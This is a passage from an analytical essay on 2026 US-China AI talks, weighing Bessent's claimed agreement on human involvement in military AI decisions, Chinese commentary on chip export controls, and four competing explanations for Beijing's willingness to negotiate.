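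Bessent described a more specific result in an interview the next day, which Reuters summarised in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

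The first commitment covers every military decision, including an air-defence system's choice of which incoming missile to shoot at, where waiting for a person can mean missing it. The last covers only the launch of a major operation, which generals and presidents already decide, so neither military would have to change anything. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation without reading it is arguably involved. The two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons refers instead to human control over the decision to use them.

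Reuters quotes no Chinese confirmation of the agreement, although the idea is close to what Xi had been saying since September. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If they meant the broader version, it goes well beyond the sentence on nuclear weapons, but a television interview is weak evidence of what another government has accepted.

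### Did anyone in China link the talks to the controls?

Few Chinese officials or commentators explicitly linked the AI talks to a failure of US chip controls. Guo and Lin did not mention the controls when they spoke about the dialogue. Wang Yi asked Washington to treat Chinese companies fairly, but he was talking about trade.

Commentators came closest to making a link in July. Asia Times (2026), a Hong Kong-based news site, summarises a view in Chinese media that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. It quotes a *Global Times* commentary of 26 July, which said that Chinese models had alarmed America's leading laboratories and that "the United States' panic makes sense". According to the commentary, Washington no longer expected to knock China out of the race and was now trying to prolong its advantage. If China kept to its own path, it would earn "the standing it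 deserves" in shaping the rules for AI. The newspaper was thus basing China's claim to a say in those rules on American failure. But the quoted passages are about Chinese models and American containment in general, and Asia Times connects them to the talks.

The Fudan researchers argued more carefully that export controls have a shrinking reach and are not a long-term solution even where they work, citing a Brookings report that the controls could speed up the development of China's own supply chain. As a result, they said, Washington was trying to keep competition over AI "stable and manageable". They also called chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. But they expected only technical consultations in phases, not a broad relaxation of the controls, and thought working-level contacts on AI would probably continue ahead of the September summit.

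Chen Xia, a columnist from Shandong province, was much gloomier. He predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on what China "truly cares about", including the easing of export controls. His forecast was fairly accurate. He would probably not have given the easing of controls such priority if he thought they had failed.

According to the *Global Times* and Fudan versions, Washington wants to talk because the controls are weak. Neither says that their failure made China more or less willing to reduce AI risks. Any such claim is an inference by outsiders and has to be based on what Beijing did.

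### Four explanations

Beijing's behaviour in 2026 could have at least four explanations, and each leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What Beijing should have done if it is right |
|---|---|
| Confidence lowers the need for deals | Avoided AI agreements after its successes, and become keener when it felt weak |
| Confidence lets China negotiate as an equal | Sought talks as a peer, without asking for chip relief first |
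| Fear of falling behind drives China to talk | Moved after an American advance, and sought protection from it |
| The agreements have little to do with chips | Behaved in much the same way whether Washington loosened or tightened its controls |

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two governments held no AI talks that year. This gives some support to the idea that confidence makes agreements unnecessary, but a simpler explanation is that the talks lapsed when a new American administration took over. In the 2025 telephone poll, people who thought China's economy was the stronger were less inclined towards cooperation. Beijing, however, was probably at its most confident after the Busan truce of October 2025, when its rare-earth controls had forced Washington to retreat, and it agreed to an AI dialogue less than seven months later.

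Confidence might still explain why Beijing agreed to so little, but Washington did not offer much more. Trump ruled out strong regulation, and even Singer, who wanted the talks, thinks a grand bargain on AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

There is more evidence that confidence helped China to negotiate as an equal. Chinese officials called the two countries leading AI powers and announced the May dialogue themselves. Their public statements on it did not mention chips, although they had complained about American restrictions at Geneva in 2024. In September, Caixin's list described the relationship as based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", whereas the White House had mentioned only fairness and reciprocity in May.

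But much of this is ordinary diplomatic language, and Xi's demand for "equal-footed consultation" in May was about trade. The Fudan researchers read Bessent's phrase about "two AI superpowers" as the first public admission that China was a peer, but he also said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", that Washington could discuss AI because "we are in the lead", and that China wanted guardrails because of this lead.

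The researchers answered that the lead was small. They cited Stanford University's figure that in March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. If the top score was around 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and the better model would win about 56% of the comparisons, a difference most users would barely notice. But the ranking measures which answers people prefer, which is weak evidence of how well a model can break into a telephone network, and the figure predates Mythos.

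Washington had already backed down twice over rare earths, which explain China's standing at least as well as chips or models do. Beijing may well have negotiated as an equal, but it could have done so even if Huawei's chips had been much worse.

Fear is the explanation that best fits the timing. Mythos appeared in April, and by mid-May the presidents had agreed to revive a dialogue that had been dormant for two years. Lee says the model was at least partly responsible for the momentum before the summit. But she describes Chinese officials worrying about what American hackers might do with a tool China lacked, which is a narrower fear than losing the whole race. A government with that worry would want access to the tool, help with repairs or a promise of restraint, and the agreements give China none of these. The incident channel might help after an attack, and resembles the alert system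 that American negotiators had proposed earlier in September.

It is also unclear whether Beijing was the one pushing. Asia Times describes the July plan, which Bessent led, as Washington's attempt to engage China. And a government that is behind does not always want agreements. Chen Xia thought the Americans wanted global rules that would lock other countries into a permanent disadvantage, and a Chinese official who shared that view would be more wary of a deal the further behind China fell. Fear can explain why Beijing started talking, but it is not a reliable way to predict what Beijing would sign.

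The order of events fits the explanation that chips had little to do with the agreements better than it fits the others. Around the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved H200 purchases by about ten Chinese companies, and the two sides agreed to talk. In November, Washington cut off access to rented chips three days before the meeting, and the two sides agreed on minimum guardrails and, by Bessent's account, on human involvement in military decisions. Chinese officials complained about the rule through the commerce ministry and discussed AI risk elsewhere. Bessent also separated the two subjects, saying the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

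November was still a weak test. China was hosting the region's leaders that week, and three days' notice was not enough to rearrange a summit that Xi had been preparing for months. The agreements also required so little of China that almost nothing could have put them at risk. China gave up no chips, models or weapons in any of the three cities, so it had little to withhold in protest. Beijing could also respond later, since the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

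The absence of chips from the talks may also have helped. If Chinese leaders felt less need to ask for relief from export controls, as MLex suggests, their diplomats could discuss AI incidents without first spending the meeting on the controls, which Singer says contributed to the failure of the Geneva talks. This is the most plausible way that confidence in domestic chips could have made cooperation easier. The effect depends on Beijing continuing not to ask for relief, and the November protest shows that it still minds losing access to American chips.

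An agreement to limit AI development would be much harder to separate from chips. If the two governments set a single cap on the computing power any company could use to train a model, it would restrain American companies first, because they have about six times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A freeze at each country's current level would make that gap permanent. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to want the single cap and refuse the freeze, whether or not they believed the controls had failed.
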